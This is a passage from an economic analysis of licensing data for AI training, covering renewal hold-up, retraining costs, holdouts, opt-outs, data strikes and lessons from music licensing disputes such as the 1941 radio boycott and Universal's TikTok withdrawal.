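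The farming weekly's licence ends on January 1, 2030, nine months before the developer plans to replace its main model. If the contract requires immediate withdrawal, the developer needs permission for those nine months, in which the archive is worth about $1 million. How much it would pay depends on when the two sides bargain:

- By June 2029, it still has time to train a clean version for $255 million, so it would pay up to $256 million.
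- In late December, its best alternative is to sell an older model for nine months, which would cost it $450 million in lost revenue. It would now pay up to $451 million.
- For a licence that starts with the autumn 2030 release, removal costs nothing extra, so it would pay no more than $1.3 million a year.

These figures are upper limits. The publisher has a reason to accept less, because it gets no fee if it refuses to renew. If the two sides split the gain equally in June 2029, the developer pays $128 million for nine months.

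In 2027, a developer that foresees the risk of a $128 million renewal demand has to weigh it against the archive's value, about $4 million over the first three years. If it puts the chance of that demand above 3 percent, it should refuse the archive even at no charge, so the publisher can't solve the problem by lowering its fee.

This problem is smaller for larger licensors. If 100,000 books are worth $500 million to the developer, the same retraining bill raises the ceiling to $755 million, about one and a half times what the developer would have paid before training. For nine months of the farming archive, the ceiling is 256 times its value. A strong end-of-term rule is therefore most likely to shut out small contributors.

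The developer could also take the archive but invest less in it, by using it only for retrieval or confining it to a removable expert. Klein and colleagues describe a similar choice in farming. In California in 1974, operators fully owned 82 percent of fruit and nut tree farms but only 25 percent of vegetable and melon farms. A tenant who loses a field after the vegetable harvest loses little, but one who has planted an orchard loses the trees. A developer that pretrains on data under a revocable licence takes the same kind of risk as the orchard tenant.

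Growers sometimes plant trees on rented land, usually under long leases whose terms are easy to write down and enforce. Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, lists three responses when a simple contract isn't enough: give up the deal, bring both sides under common ownership, or add safeguards to the contract. The developer could correspondingly leave the archive out, buy it, or agree on rules for renewal.

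### Ten licensors and one retraining bill

A developer with several licensors can spread the cost of removal over all of them only if it can remove their data together. Suppose it has ten licensors, each with data worth $4 million over the renewal term, and a clean model costs $255 million.

If all ten licences expire on the same day, the developer can drop them all with one training run. It would lose $255 million and data worth $40 million. The licensors therefore can't get more than $295 million between them, because above that the developer would do better to retrain.

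This works only if the developer negotiates the renewals as a package. If nine licensors have already signed, the tenth can threaten the developer with the whole bill and ask for up to $259 million. The developer should therefore make each renewal conditional on all the others.

If the dates are far enough apart that each would need its own training run, and none falls near a planned release, each licensor can threaten the developer with a new training bill of $255 million. If the developer deals with them one at a time, it could end up paying ten times $259 million, or $2.59 billion.

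A developer that looks ahead can avoid most of this. The last licensor can still ask for $259 million. When the ninth licence expires, however, dropping both remaining licensors would cost the developer $263 million, so it would pay the ninth only $4 million. The same reasoning applies to the first eight. The payments again total $295 million, but nearly all of that goes to the last licensor.

| Expiry dates | How the developer bargains | Most it would pay in total | How the ten divide it |
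|---|---|---|---|
| All on a planned release date | In any order | $40 million | $4 million each |
| All on one day between releases | As a package | $295 million | $29.5 million each on average |
| Spread out | One at a time, without looking ahead | $2.59 billion | $259 million each |
| Spread out | Looking ahead to later demands | $295 million | $4 million each for the first nine, $259 million for the last |

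Common expiry dates are still much safer for the developer. With staggered dates, it has to guess years in advance what later licensors will demand, and it may pay the first few in the hope that the rest will be reasonable. To escape their demands, it must also drop data it has already paid to use for longer. Every licensor would also want the latest expiry date.

### Agreeing on the price or the timing in advance

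The developer's most direct protection is an option to renew at a preset price. If the 2027 contract lets the developer renew for three years at $4 million, the cost of retraining no longer affects the fee. The publisher gives up the right to refuse renewal and the chance to charge more if the archive turns out to be worth more.

The publisher should charge for the option to renew, because the developer will use it only when the price is favourable. Suppose the archive is equally likely to be worth $8 million or $2 million over the second term, and the licence ends on a release date, so removing the archive costs nothing extra. The developer renews only if the archive is worth $8 million, gaining $4 million after paying the $4 million renewal price. The option is therefore worth $2 million to the developer in 2027.

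A shorter option would cost the publisher less. The developer could have the right to extend the licence only until its next release. In the weekly's case, that would be a nine-month extension for about $1 million. The publisher could then refuse further renewal or set a new price. This would avoid most of the hold-up problem, because those nine months are when removing the data is expensive.

Long notice periods also reduce the retraining bill. If a developer releases a model every 18 months and needs six months to train and test it, 24 months' notice always leaves time to drop the data from a planned release, but the publisher may have to wait the full two years. A rule that requires removal only at the next release has much the same effect. If the contract sets a final deadline and the release slips towards it, the developer again faces the retraining bill and the publisher regains its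 bargaining power.

### Arbitration and bonds

An arbitrator could set the renewal fee at what the archive would be worth for training a new model, ignoring the cost of retraining the existing one. Williamson thinks arbitration preserves a relationship better than a lawsuit does. Arbitrators can interrupt witnesses to ask for technical explanations, and they generally presume that the contract will continue. But if an arbitrator can order a renewal, the contributor loses the right to refuse one.

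Arbitration also needs penalties large enough to deter a party from ignoring it. Klein and colleagues cite a 1952 case in which a delivery union sanctioned a strike against the New York Daily News despite having agreed to arbitrate disputes and not to strike. The arbitrator found $2,000 in damages and set a $5,000 penalty for any repeat, which a court then overturned.

Another safeguard is a bond, money that a party loses if it breaks its promise. Klein and colleagues suggest that a peach farmer might ask a pickers' union for one, since the union could otherwise demand higher wages once the fruit was ripe. A publisher could leave part of its licence fee with a third party on similar terms. But no farming weekly could post a bond large enough to deter it from demanding $128 million. Reputation may do more to restrain a news agency that sells to several developers every year, but it offers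 little protection against an owner selling one old archive.

### Most-favoured-nation clauses

A most-favoured-nation clause entitles one licensor to any better terms that the developer later gives another. The music publisher Kobalt got one from ElevenLabs, which makes a music generator, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Kobalt’s AI deal with Suno rival ElevenLabs guarantees publishing ‘parity’*. If any owner of recordings negotiates better terms, Kobalt's terms automatically improve to match. The deal splits royalties roughly equally between songs and recordings, whereas streaming services pay about three-quarters to the recording side.

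Kobalt wanted parity with record labels, but a similar clause could also limit hold-up. Suppose nine of the ten licensors have renewed at $4 million each and all have most-favoured-nation clauses. For every dollar above $4 million that the developer pays the tenth, it must also pay each of the other nine a dollar more. It would therefore pay the tenth at most $29.5 million. At that price, the tenth's fee and the increases for the other nine total $259 million, which is what dropping the tenth would cost. Without the clauses, the tenth could have asked for the whole $259 million. The clauses also reduce what licensors lose by signing early instead of waiting to be last.

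The clause makes it expensive to pay more for better data. Music Business Worldwide notes that Kobalt's clause may deter large record companies that want a bigger share than publishers get. A developer whose contracts all contain such clauses might have to leave out its most valuable potential licensor.

### Paying contributors to stay

Retention payments are money that a developer pays contributors not to withdraw data it has already used. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivized Federated Learning and Unlearning*, modelled them for federated learning, in which many people train a shared model on their own devices and send a central server only their changes to it. Their game has four stages:

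1. The server offers a menu of contracts, each with an amount of data and a reward.
2. Users choose a contract and train the model.
3. Users find out how poorly the model fits their own data, which suggests how unusual their data is and how much privacy they are giving up. Some ask to leave.
4. The server offers some of them payments to stay. Everyone who stays then trains the model further to remove the influence of those who left.

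Anyone who leaves must return the whole reward. Otherwise, people could join, collect the money and withdraw. The retention payment just covers what staying would cost the user:

*retention payment = cost of the user's unlearning work + user's privacy cost − reward for training*

In a simulation with 5,000 users, planning training rewards and retention payments together cut the server's costs by about 54 percent compared with setting the rewards first and considering retention only afterwards, and by up to 12 percent compared with offering no retention payments. These savings came at the users' expense. But users often gained from having a right to withdraw when unlearning was expensive, because the server didn't know their individual costs when it wrote the contracts and had to overpay most of them.

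Hold-up can't happen in this game because the server makes the last offer and by then knows what each user would accept. A publisher with a lawyer would instead name its own price, and having to return a $4 million fee would not deter the farming weekly from demanding a share of $256 million.

Han, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Ignorance*, study a mobile network operator that doesn't know its users' preferences. It announces a price for each unit of data that users leave in its model, then raises the price step by step. The operator wants to minimise two costs:

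*cost of withdrawals = α × accuracy lost + β × retraining time*

Here α and β are the weights the operator gives to accuracy and time. Retraining time is zero if nobody withdraws data, but any withdrawal triggers retraining on all the data that remains. So once the operator has bought as much data as it wants at ordinary prices, it tries to avoid retraining altogether by offering still higher prices, which it pays only if every user agrees to leave all their data in. It gives up when this would cost more than it saves. The developer with ten licensors needs the same kind of all-or-nothing offer.

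In simulations with ten users, this method achieved at least 99 percent of the total benefit of personalised prices, which would require the operator to know everyone's preferences. The share fell to 61 percent when users offered more data than the operator wanted, because the operator couldn't tell whose offers to turn down.

Han and colleagues assume that no user tries to influence the price, which is a strong assumption when any one of ten users can trigger retraining. They argue that collusion would be self-defeating because users who withheld data together would make their own service worse. That may be true of phone customers, but a farming publisher gains little from a better model and may compete with it. Concern for accuracy also had little effect in the simulation. The users who cared most about accuracy left 73 percent of their data in, compared with 75 percent for those who cared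 least.

### When the contributor has no leverage

Developers can also protect themselves so well that the end date becomes meaningless. If the licence bans only new training, the developer avoids the cost of removing the archive from its existing model and would pay only for what the archive could add to its next one. If the old model could write farming text that supplied 80 percent of that benefit, the developer would pay at most $800,000 for three more years, down from $4 million, or nothing if it no longer needed the archive.

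In effect, the publisher has sold the archive outright, and it should have charged for that in 2027. If a publisher accepts $4 million for three years instead of $5 million for ever, and doesn't require removal, it gives the developer a discount and gets little in return.

The developer can then hold up the publisher. Suppose the publisher has spent $500,000 tagging and converting its archive for one developer's system, and no other developer can use that work. At renewal, the developer can offer only slightly more than the next-best buyer would pay for the untagged archive, as the publisher did with the press owner. To avoid this, the publisher should recover the cost of any custom work during the first term.

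Requiring removal at the next planned release gives the publisher some leverage without letting it charge for an extra training run. The developer can comply cheaply, but its next model will be worse without the archive, so it would pay up to $4 million to keep it for three more years. The contract must also keep text written by the old model out of the new one's training data, or the publisher's leverage falls back to $800,000.

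## What happens when contributors refuse to join

A publisher that refuses a licence from the start cannot threaten the developer with the expense of removing its data from a trained model. Economists call such an owner a holdout, whether it wants a higher price or objects on principle. The developer loses only what the publisher's archive would have added to the model, which depends on what other data it can train on.

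### When one refusal matters

Suppose twelve farming weeklies report much the same news. A model trained on all twelve would earn the developer $20 million from farmers. With eleven it would earn $19.9 million, and with none it would earn $8 million. The most that one weekly can charge is the difference its own archive makes:

*highest price for one holdout = value of the model with its data − value without it*

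A developer that negotiated with the twelve weeklies separately would pay each at most $100,000, or $1.2 million in total, but it would lose $12 million if all twelve refused together. The weeklies are close substitutes, so each one weakens the others' bargaining position.

The opposite happens if the developer needs every source. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed this case in 1838, using the example of copper and zinc, which are both needed to make brass. In the standard version, the sellers have no costs and demand is Q = 1 − P, where P is the total price of everything the buyer needs and Q is the quantity sold. A single seller of all the inputs earns P × (1 − P), which is highest when it charges 0.5 and sells 0.5.

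Now suppose ten sellers each own one essential part. One of them charges p while the other nine charge R between them, so it earns p × (1 − p − R) and its best price is (1 − R) ÷ 2. If all ten charge the same, R is 9p:

*p = (1 − 9p) ÷ 2, so p = 1/11 ≈ 0.09*

If 100 developers valued the full set of data at amounts spread evenly up to $1 million, a single owner would charge $500,000 and sell to 50 of them. Ten owners setting prices separately would charge about $91,000 each, and only nine developers would pay the combined $909,000.

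The ten sellers also lose, earning $8.3 million in total, a third of the $25 million that a single owner would make. Each charges too much because it ignores the sales that its higher price takes from the other nine. A seller that cut its price alone would earn less, so the ten would have to set prices together, which is one argument for collective licensing. If one owner refuses to sell at any price, the other nine sell nothing.

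Most web text has close substitutes. Hundreds of sites explain when to sow winter barley, for example, and a model can learn it from any of them. Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, quotes Meta telling the Copyright Office that training data is "highly substitutable" as long as the collection is large and diverse.

Data is more likely to be essential in narrow markets. A developer that wants to train on a recorded song usually needs permission for both the composition and the recording, which often have different owners. It can build a music generator without one independent label, but would struggle without the major catalogues. A factory's fault logs may be the only record of how a certain machine breaks down. Training data in languages with few speakers may also depend on a handful of publishers.

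### Training without the sites that opted out

Website owners can turn away AI crawlers with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may collect. Many major sites began doing so in mid-2023. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what developers lose by complying. They took FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling earlier. This cut the text by 8 percent. They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens from each of the original and filtered collections.

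The model trained on everything averaged 42.5 across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the one trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8. That lead comes from a single test, and without it the second model is 0.3 points behind, still a tiny difference. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4 percent of the text, the average barely moved.

The models were too small for this result to be conclusive. On one five-option test, they scored about 20 percent, which is what guessing would give. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering many subjects, they scored 32 percent. A model that has hardly learned a subject can't lose much from missing some of the training data. Fan and colleagues point out that larger models memorise more and learn faster, so the gap may grow with model size.

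The researchers did find that excluding opted-out sites lowered scores in medicine. They took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without those sites and trained it on another 100 billion tokens, with or without medical sites such as WebMD and JAMA Network. Including the medical sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Restoring news sites, or mathematics and science sites, did not consistently improve scores in those subjects. But the medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens and the news sites only 1 billion, so the difference in results may partly reflect the amount of text restored.

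Opting out also removed less text than the owners might expect. The share of documents containing a long word-for-word match with New York Times material fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent, because many other sites had republished the material. If a newspaper refuses a licence, its articles may therefore still enter the training set through copies on other sites.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a language model whose developers checked which sites blocked AI crawlers in January 2025 and removed those sites' pages from web data going back to 2013. If they couldn't retrieve a site's robots.txt file, they treated its pages as usable. For a website owner, this works much like revoking a licence from the next training run onward, because old pages are removed from the training data but models already trained on them don't change.

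### When a whole country's publishers are missing

Norwegian publishers' organisations complained to their government in late 2023 about AI companies using their material, and the government asked the National Library to find out how much it was worth. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on two collections. The larger had 82 billion words, including copyrighted books and newspapers controlled by publishers, and the smaller left these out and had 40 billion. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the model trained on the smaller collection went through its text more times.

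Across 28 Norwegian tasks, the model with the copyrighted material scored 6.7 percent higher on average. To find out which material helped, the researchers gave the smaller collection's model extra training on one kind at a time:

| Material added | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.2% |
| Fiction | −1.4% |

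The extra training may explain part of these gains, since the comparison model had none. The result for fiction probably depends as much on the tests used as on the novels themselves. Adding fiction made the model's writing more varied, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of creative writing and understanding of plot.

Newspapers mattered in the Norwegian study, whereas removing 1,158 news publishers from an English collection made almost no difference. The Norwegian researchers removed nearly all of a country's newspapers and books, in a language with far fewer other sources. A single Norwegian newspaper might still be easy to replace. After seeing the results, some rights holders demanded that earlier agreements be reinterpreted, and the team had to drop about a billion words of newspaper text from the smaller collection. Models trained on the remaining text performed as well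 as those trained before the removal.

A developer can also get round a national refusal by starting from a foreign model. When the team started with Mistral 7B, which was trained mainly on English, adding the copyrighted Norwegian material made very little difference. The material may matter less to a model already trained on so much text. But Mistral doesn't disclose its training data, which may have included some of the same books and newspapers.

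### Training only on openly licensed text

If every owner of ordinary copyrighted text refused to license it, developers could still use works in the public domain and works under open licences, which let anyone use them for any purpose. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including court decisions, patents, Wikipedia, open-source code and the transcripts of more than a million videos. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on this text, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets.

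A developer that can fall back on open text doesn't have to accept whatever price a publisher asks. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Meta trained its successor, Llama 3, on 15 trillion tokens. There may not be enough open text to match that, and it will contain little of the farming weekly's material or of last week's news.

Even in this collection, some authors may not have agreed. Kandpal and colleagues left out several large sources because people often repost others' work under a licence they have no right to grant. They also acknowledge that someone who chose an open licence may never have thought about AI. Common open licences such as Creative Commons are irrevocable, so an author who now objects can stop offering new copies under the licence but can't withdraw permission already given.

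### Data strikes

Contributors who are easy to replace individually may have more power if they leave together. *Data Leverage* (2020) calls this a data strike, in which people withhold or delete data so that a company has less to train on. Strikers can target one part of a service, such as film recommendations for a single genre. They can also recruit heavy users, whose data has a disproportionate influence. Organisers can estimate how many people they need from learning curves, which show how performance improves as data grows.

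A small simulation shows why the choice of target matters. Suppose that more data steadily reduces a model's avoidable errors, at a rate typical of language models:

*errors after the strike = errors before × (1 − share of data withdrawn)^−0.28*

In the simulation, errors rise by 3 percent if contributors withdraw 10 percent of the data, by 21 percent if they withdraw half, and by 91 percent if they withdraw 90 percent. A general strike would therefore need very wide support to do much damage. But if the people who wrote 90 percent of all farming text withdrew it together, the model's errors about farming might nearly double, even though the whole training set would shrink by less than one percent. The simulation probably exaggerates the damage, because it assumes that all text is equally useful and that a model learns about farming only from farming text.

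A strike also makes it more profitable for any one contributor to break it. Each of the twelve weeklies is worth only $100,000 to the developer when the other eleven have joined. If the other eleven refuse, the twelfth could be worth millions, and the developer can offer it a large share of that to sign.

To affect existing models as well, the strikers would need revocable licences that require removal.

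### Who withdraws, and when bargaining fails

Many owners have a more ordinary reason to withdraw, since publishing openly no longer pays. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes publishers losing readers and advertising revenue while AI systems use their work to answer questions. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told Axios in June 2025 that Google collected 18 pages for every visitor it sent to a publisher, up from two a decade earlier. He put the figure at 1,500 for OpenAI and 60,000 for Anthropic.

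According to a law-and-economics argument from 2026, how close owners are to breaking even predicts which of them will withdraw. Universities and government agencies will mostly keep publishing, because salaries, public funding and legal duties support their work whether or not AI companies pay. A niche forum funded by advertising might close its pages after a modest fall in traffic. Owners whose finances are changing fall between these two groups and need watching, because they could either keep publishing or withdraw.

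The New York Times and Gearspace, a forum for audio engineers, are contrasting examples in this argument. The Times blocks AI crawlers and has sued OpenAI, but subscriptions and advertising would keep it publishing whether or not AI companies paid it. It refuses in order to get a better price, and in 2025 it licensed content to Amazon. Gearspace has decades of specialised advice and far fewer ways to earn money. If it closed its pages, AI developers could lose a source of knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

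On this view, outside help with licensing makes sense only if the data is valuable for training, the owner would otherwise withdraw it, and the two sides can't reach a deal themselves. Bargaining is most likely to fail with small owners, because they have no licensing staff and a developer can't afford to find and negotiate with thousands of them without knowing what each one's data is worth. Guaranteeing everyone a payment could give sites that now publish freely a reason to put up barriers and claim it.

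The argument's weak point is that it is hard to tell which owners are really close to withdrawing, since every owner would want to seem so if that brought in money. The proposed solution is to judge owners by what they do, such as restricting access or trying and failing to reach a deal. That helps, but an owner can restrict access for show. Withdrawal may also come too late to affect old material, because developers often keep copies. If a forum closes in 2027, developers mainly lose what its members would have written there afterwards.

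### Whether there are too many owners to license

Stratton, a former deputy general counsel of the Association of American Publishers, argues that critics who say it would be impossible to find and pay everyone are confusing professional work with the whole internet. The association has about 110 members, and one publisher's licence could cover more than 100,000 titles. Books3, a pirated collection that developers have reportedly used, has around 190,000. Fifteen news groups account for about 10 percent of the web addresses in OpenWebText, an open imitation of an early OpenAI training set, and 12 percent of those in its successor.

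Those figures also show how much the fifteen news groups leave uncovered. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), the law professor Matthew Sag calculates that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. Even then, the text would lack the variety a general model needs. Sag argues that developers can sign deals with a few large owners, but that a typical work adds almost nothing to a model and nobody manages the rights to most works. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made a similar case to the British government, adding that even a small negotiating cost could exceed one work's share of the model's value.

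Rough arithmetic suggests that developers could license professional publishers, but not the rest of the web one owner at a time. If each contract costs $20,000 to negotiate, deals with 110 publishers and fifteen news groups would cost $2.5 million, about 1 percent of the $205 million training run in the earlier example. If a developer would pay $500 million for all 15 trillion tokens, a blog of 200,000 tokens would be worth about $7 at the average price, less than the cost of processing even a $50 standard form.

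End dates raise these costs because the parties must renegotiate. With three-year terms, the developer in this example would have about 42 renewals a year, which a small legal team could handle. Each renewal of the blog's licence would cost another $50 for $7 of data.

Stratton also uses Meta's statement about substitutes to argue that a few refusals wouldn't hurt any model. That is probably right, but it undermines the case for high fees, because a developer won't pay much to a publisher it can easily do without. A publisher that is hard to replace can charge more, but its refusal would also hurt the model.

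Existing deals are weak evidence of how well this market works. Stratton suspects that developers sign fewer licences than they could, and sometimes keep them secret, because a visible licensing market would weaken their fair use defence. *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing* (Lemley and Noti-Victor, 2025) suggests instead that large companies may pay for licences they don't need to raise their rivals' costs. Each explanation could be true of different companies, and we can't tell from the prices which one applies to a given company. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 of 73 publicly known deals didn't disclose an amount.

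The person who wrote the text often can't refuse. Jia and colleagues report that Reddit had made $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the people who wrote the posts. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in those posts, as Sag notes, but its users have given it the right to license them. A user who objects can stop posting, but Reddit goes on licensing what they have already written. Only six of the 73 deals mentioned sharing revenue with contributors.

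### Whether synthetic data can replace a holdout

A developer that can't get an archive may try to generate similar text with a model. This works best when the archive teaches a skill whose results a computer can check. For example, a model can write a million arithmetic problems with answers, and a program can discard the wrong ones. But generated text can't replace facts recorded only in the archive, such as a farming weekly's count of the sheep that died in one valley in 1974.

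Synthetic data helps a developer less against a holdout than against an owner who threatens not to renew, because a developer facing a holdout doesn't yet have a model trained on the archive to generate that data. It could use another company's model that has already learned from the archive, but this may create legal problems. Kandpal and colleagues excluded all text written by language models from their dataset because nobody has established whether a developer can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

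Quality also limits the use of synthetic data. ICLE warns that models forced to rely mainly on it could get worse. When each generation of models is trained mostly on the previous one's output, errors build up and rare facts disappear. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing in human writing from any owner willing to license it. Synthetic data can therefore make any one source easier to replace without making human writing unnecessary.

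### Whether a right to leave brings people in

Some owners who refuse a perpetual licence might accept one they can revoke. Consider a voice actor who sees a 20 percent chance that she will lose work to a model trained on her recordings. If that happens, she would lose $30,000 under a perpetual licence, but only $5,000 if she can have the recordings removed at the next release. She would therefore want at least $6,000 for a perpetual licence but only $1,000 for a revocable one. A developer that values the recordings at $3,000 would pay enough only for the revocable licence.

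The deal works only if the developer can wait to remove her recordings until a training run it has already planned. An extra run would cost $255,000 per withdrawal, using the earlier figure for 1,000 withdrawals. At a 20 percent chance of removal, the expected cost would be $51,000, far more than her recordings are worth. A right that only stopped new training on her recordings would cost the developer less, but she would probably still refuse because the existing model could go on imitating her.

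A novelist has less to gain from the same right. If she withdraws her books because AI-written novels are taking her readers, a model retrained without them will write nearly as well, since it has thousands of other books to learn from. The same is true if she refuses to join in the first place. Revocation protects her income only if the model was imitating her in particular, though she may still want the right as a matter of principle.

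There is little evidence on how many people would change their minds. More than 30,000 creators had signed a statement against unlicensed AI training by the end of October 2024, according to Stratton, but the statement didn't cover whether they would accept a licence, or on what terms. The Norwegian study is more encouraging, because rights holders who had protested about AI training still agreed to let researchers train on their books and newspapers, on the understanding that nobody would release the resulting models. They limited what could be done with the models as well as the files, which few commercial licences are known to do.

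## What music and film show about permissions that run out

Music and film companies have dealt with expiring permissions for about a century, and their disputes can test bargaining theory. The theory predicts that a refusal will do little harm to a buyer that can find substitutes, but that the renewal price will jump once the buyer has built the licensed work into something it can't easily change. Having a court or tribunal set the price should prevent that jump, but the owner would lose the right to refuse.

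### Who can refuse to license a song

Recorded music usually involves two copyrights. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You", so she and her publisher control the song, meaning its melody and words. Whitney Houston's record label controls her recording of it. A streaming service needs permission for both.

An owner's power to refuse depends on how the buyer wants to use the music. In 2015 the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and the Music Marketplace* reported that American radio stations, bars and websites mostly buy blanket licences, which cover every song in a society's repertoire for a flat fee or a share of revenue. Two societies, ASCAP and BMI, represented over 90 percent of the songs available for licensing. Both have been under antitrust settlements called consent decrees since 1941, and must license anyone who applies. If they can't agree on a fee with an applicant, a federal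 judge in New York sets a reasonable one.

Anyone who wants to record a new version of a released song can use a statutory licence. Congress created it in 1909 because it feared that the Aeolian Company, which made player pianos, would buy exclusive rights to songs and monopolise piano rolls. The rate started at 2 cents a copy and had reached only 9.1 cents by 2015, although inflation alone would have taken it past 50. Owners and buyers may agree on a different price, but buyers have little reason to pay more than the statutory rate, so it works as a ceiling.

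The Copyright Royalty Board, a tribunal of three judges, sets these rates. Its ringtone decision shows how much a regulated price can depend on earlier private deals. Ringtone sellers weren't sure that the statutory licence covered them, so many negotiated with publishers and paid far more than the rate for a full song. When the board later set a ringtone rate, publishers offered those deals as evidence and got 24 cents per ringtone.

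The board also sets rates for playing recordings on internet radio when the two sides can't agree. In December 2015, it set them for the next five years (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Labels can still refuse to license their recordings to on-demand services such as Spotify.

Putting a song in a film, series or game requires a synchronisation licence from the song's owner, plus permission from the owner of any existing recording. Either owner can refuse. *Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026) gives licensing a series theme song as an example of a deal valuable enough to negotiate individually.

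| Use in the United States | Can the song's owner refuse? | Can the recording's owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Internet radio | Not while ASCAP or BMI licenses the song | No, if the service meets the statutory conditions |
| New recording of a released song | No | Not involved |
| On-demand streaming | Mostly no | Yes |
| Film, series or game | Yes | Yes |

### The radio boycott of 1941

ASCAP's agreements with American radio stations ran out on December 31, 1940. Stations had been paying 5 percent of their advertising revenue, and ASCAP wanted more. Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music* says ASCAP planned to triple its fees, while WorldHistory.us puts the demand at 7.5 percent. On January 1, 1941, the big networks and most stations stopped playing ASCAP's music.

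The broadcasters seemed to have little to replace ASCAP's music with. ASCAP had about 2 million works, including those of Irving Berlin and Cole Porter, according to Time magazine. BMI, the rival that the broadcasters had set up in 1939, had 200,000, and Radio World calls most of BMI's early tunes third-rate. The comedian Jack Benny could no longer play his own theme song on air.

Stations replaced ASCAP's songs with Latin American music, classical melodies and songs that were out of copyright, such as "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair", which they played so often that Time magazine joked about it. They also played country music and rhythm and blues, which ASCAP had looked down on.

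The Mutual network left the boycott and signed with ASCAP in the first half of the year. NBC signed by the end of the summer, and the boycott ended in October. NBC agreed to pay 2.75 percent of its network sales and 2.25 percent of local sales. Radio World calls this less than half of what ASCAP had earned before, but the network rate is slightly more than half of the old 5 percent.

Nearly all the country's best-known songwriters sold through one organisation, and the broadcasters still won. Listeners accepted substitutes, at least for ten months. The fixed expiry date also helped the broadcasters by giving them time to prepare. The trade magazine Broadcasting reported in the summer of 1940 that BMI already had 300 member stations. If ASCAP had been able to revoke its licences without notice in 1938, stations would have had no BMI to turn to.

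AI developers would be in a stronger position than the radio stations were, because their existing models would keep what they had learned, whereas a station that had played Cole Porter throughout 1940 could no longer play his music on New Year's Day. Publishers who refused together would also risk a long-term loss like ASCAP's. BMI survived after the boycott, and the public still liked the music it had discovered during it. Similarly, developers that had paid to build a large collection of openly licensed text would probably keep using it after the publishers came back.

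### Publishers try to withdraw from Pandora

By about 2010 some big music publishers thought ASCAP was charging online services too little. They couldn't tell ASCAP to refuse Pandora, an internet radio company, because the consent decree required ASCAP to license every applicant. So they tried to withdraw only their digital rights and deal with Pandora themselves, while ASCAP went on collecting from bars and ordinary radio.

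EMI threatened to leave altogether unless ASCAP allowed this, and ASCAP changed its rules. EMI's withdrawal took effect on May 1, 2011, Sony/ATV's on January 1, 2013, and Universal's on July 1, 2013. Pandora signed a separate licence with each of them, at higher rates than ASCAP's.

The court that later heard the Pandora case found that Sony/ATV and Universal had declined to provide lists of the works they represented, so Pandora didn't know which songs to remove. A buyer in that position can't refuse a high price by dropping the songs, even if its software could delete any of them in seconds. A training licence should therefore identify the licensed files from the start, so that the developer can find them if it needs to leave them out.

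In September 2013 a federal judge ruled that the consent decree didn't allow partial withdrawals. The Second Circuit appeals court agreed in *Pandora Media, Inc. v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2015). As long as a publisher's songs were in ASCAP's repertoire, ASCAP had to license them to every eligible user. The publishers could still refuse Pandora by leaving ASCAP completely, but then they would have had to license every bar and radio station in the country themselves.

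The courts also settled the price for 2011 to 2015. Pandora offered 1.70 percent of revenue. ASCAP wanted 1.85 percent for the first two years, 2.5 percent for the third and 3 percent for the last two. The judge set 1.85 percent for all five years, and declined to use the publishers' more expensive direct deals as a guide because of how they had negotiated them. The ruling came in March 2014, more than three years into the licence, and Pandora had the right to play ASCAP's music the whole time.

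This is the arbitrator's solution to hold-up in practice, since a publisher can't demand a huge renewal fee if the music keeps playing while a judge decides what is reasonable. But the same rule meant that publishers couldn't refuse one service without losing the rest of their ASCAP income, whether they objected to the price or to the service itself. The publishers had also expected to do better without the judge, and their direct deals with Pandora suggest they were right.

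### Universal takes its music off TikTok

Universal, the largest record company, could refuse to renew its 2021 agreement with TikTok when it expired on January 31, 2024, because American law has no statutory licence for the music in TikTok videos. According to Fortune (2024), the agreement had given Universal no share of TikTok's revenue, partly because TikTok's advertising business was still small. Three years later TikTok was making about $20 billion a year from advertising. Because the licence was short, Universal could renegotiate a price set before either side knew how large TikTok would become.

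TikTok started removing the music that night and muted existing videos that used it, a spokesperson said in WNYC's *TikTok removes music from UMG artists, including Olivia Rodrigo and Taylor Swift* (2024). About three months later, the companies announced a new agreement that promised better pay for Universal's artists and songwriters and protections against generative AI, though TikTok (2024) gave no figures. They signed another multi-year deal on May 22, 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music Group and TikTok strike new multi-year licensing deal*.

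Universal had said that people who heard the catchiest part of a song on TikTok might not stream the rest. TikTok replied that it helped people discover music. *The Value of Silence*, a study in the journal *Marketing Science*, used the dispute to test both claims. It followed 235,741 tracks on Spotify and YouTube from October 2023 to April 2024, and compared Universal's tracks with Sony's and Warner's, which had stayed on TikTok.

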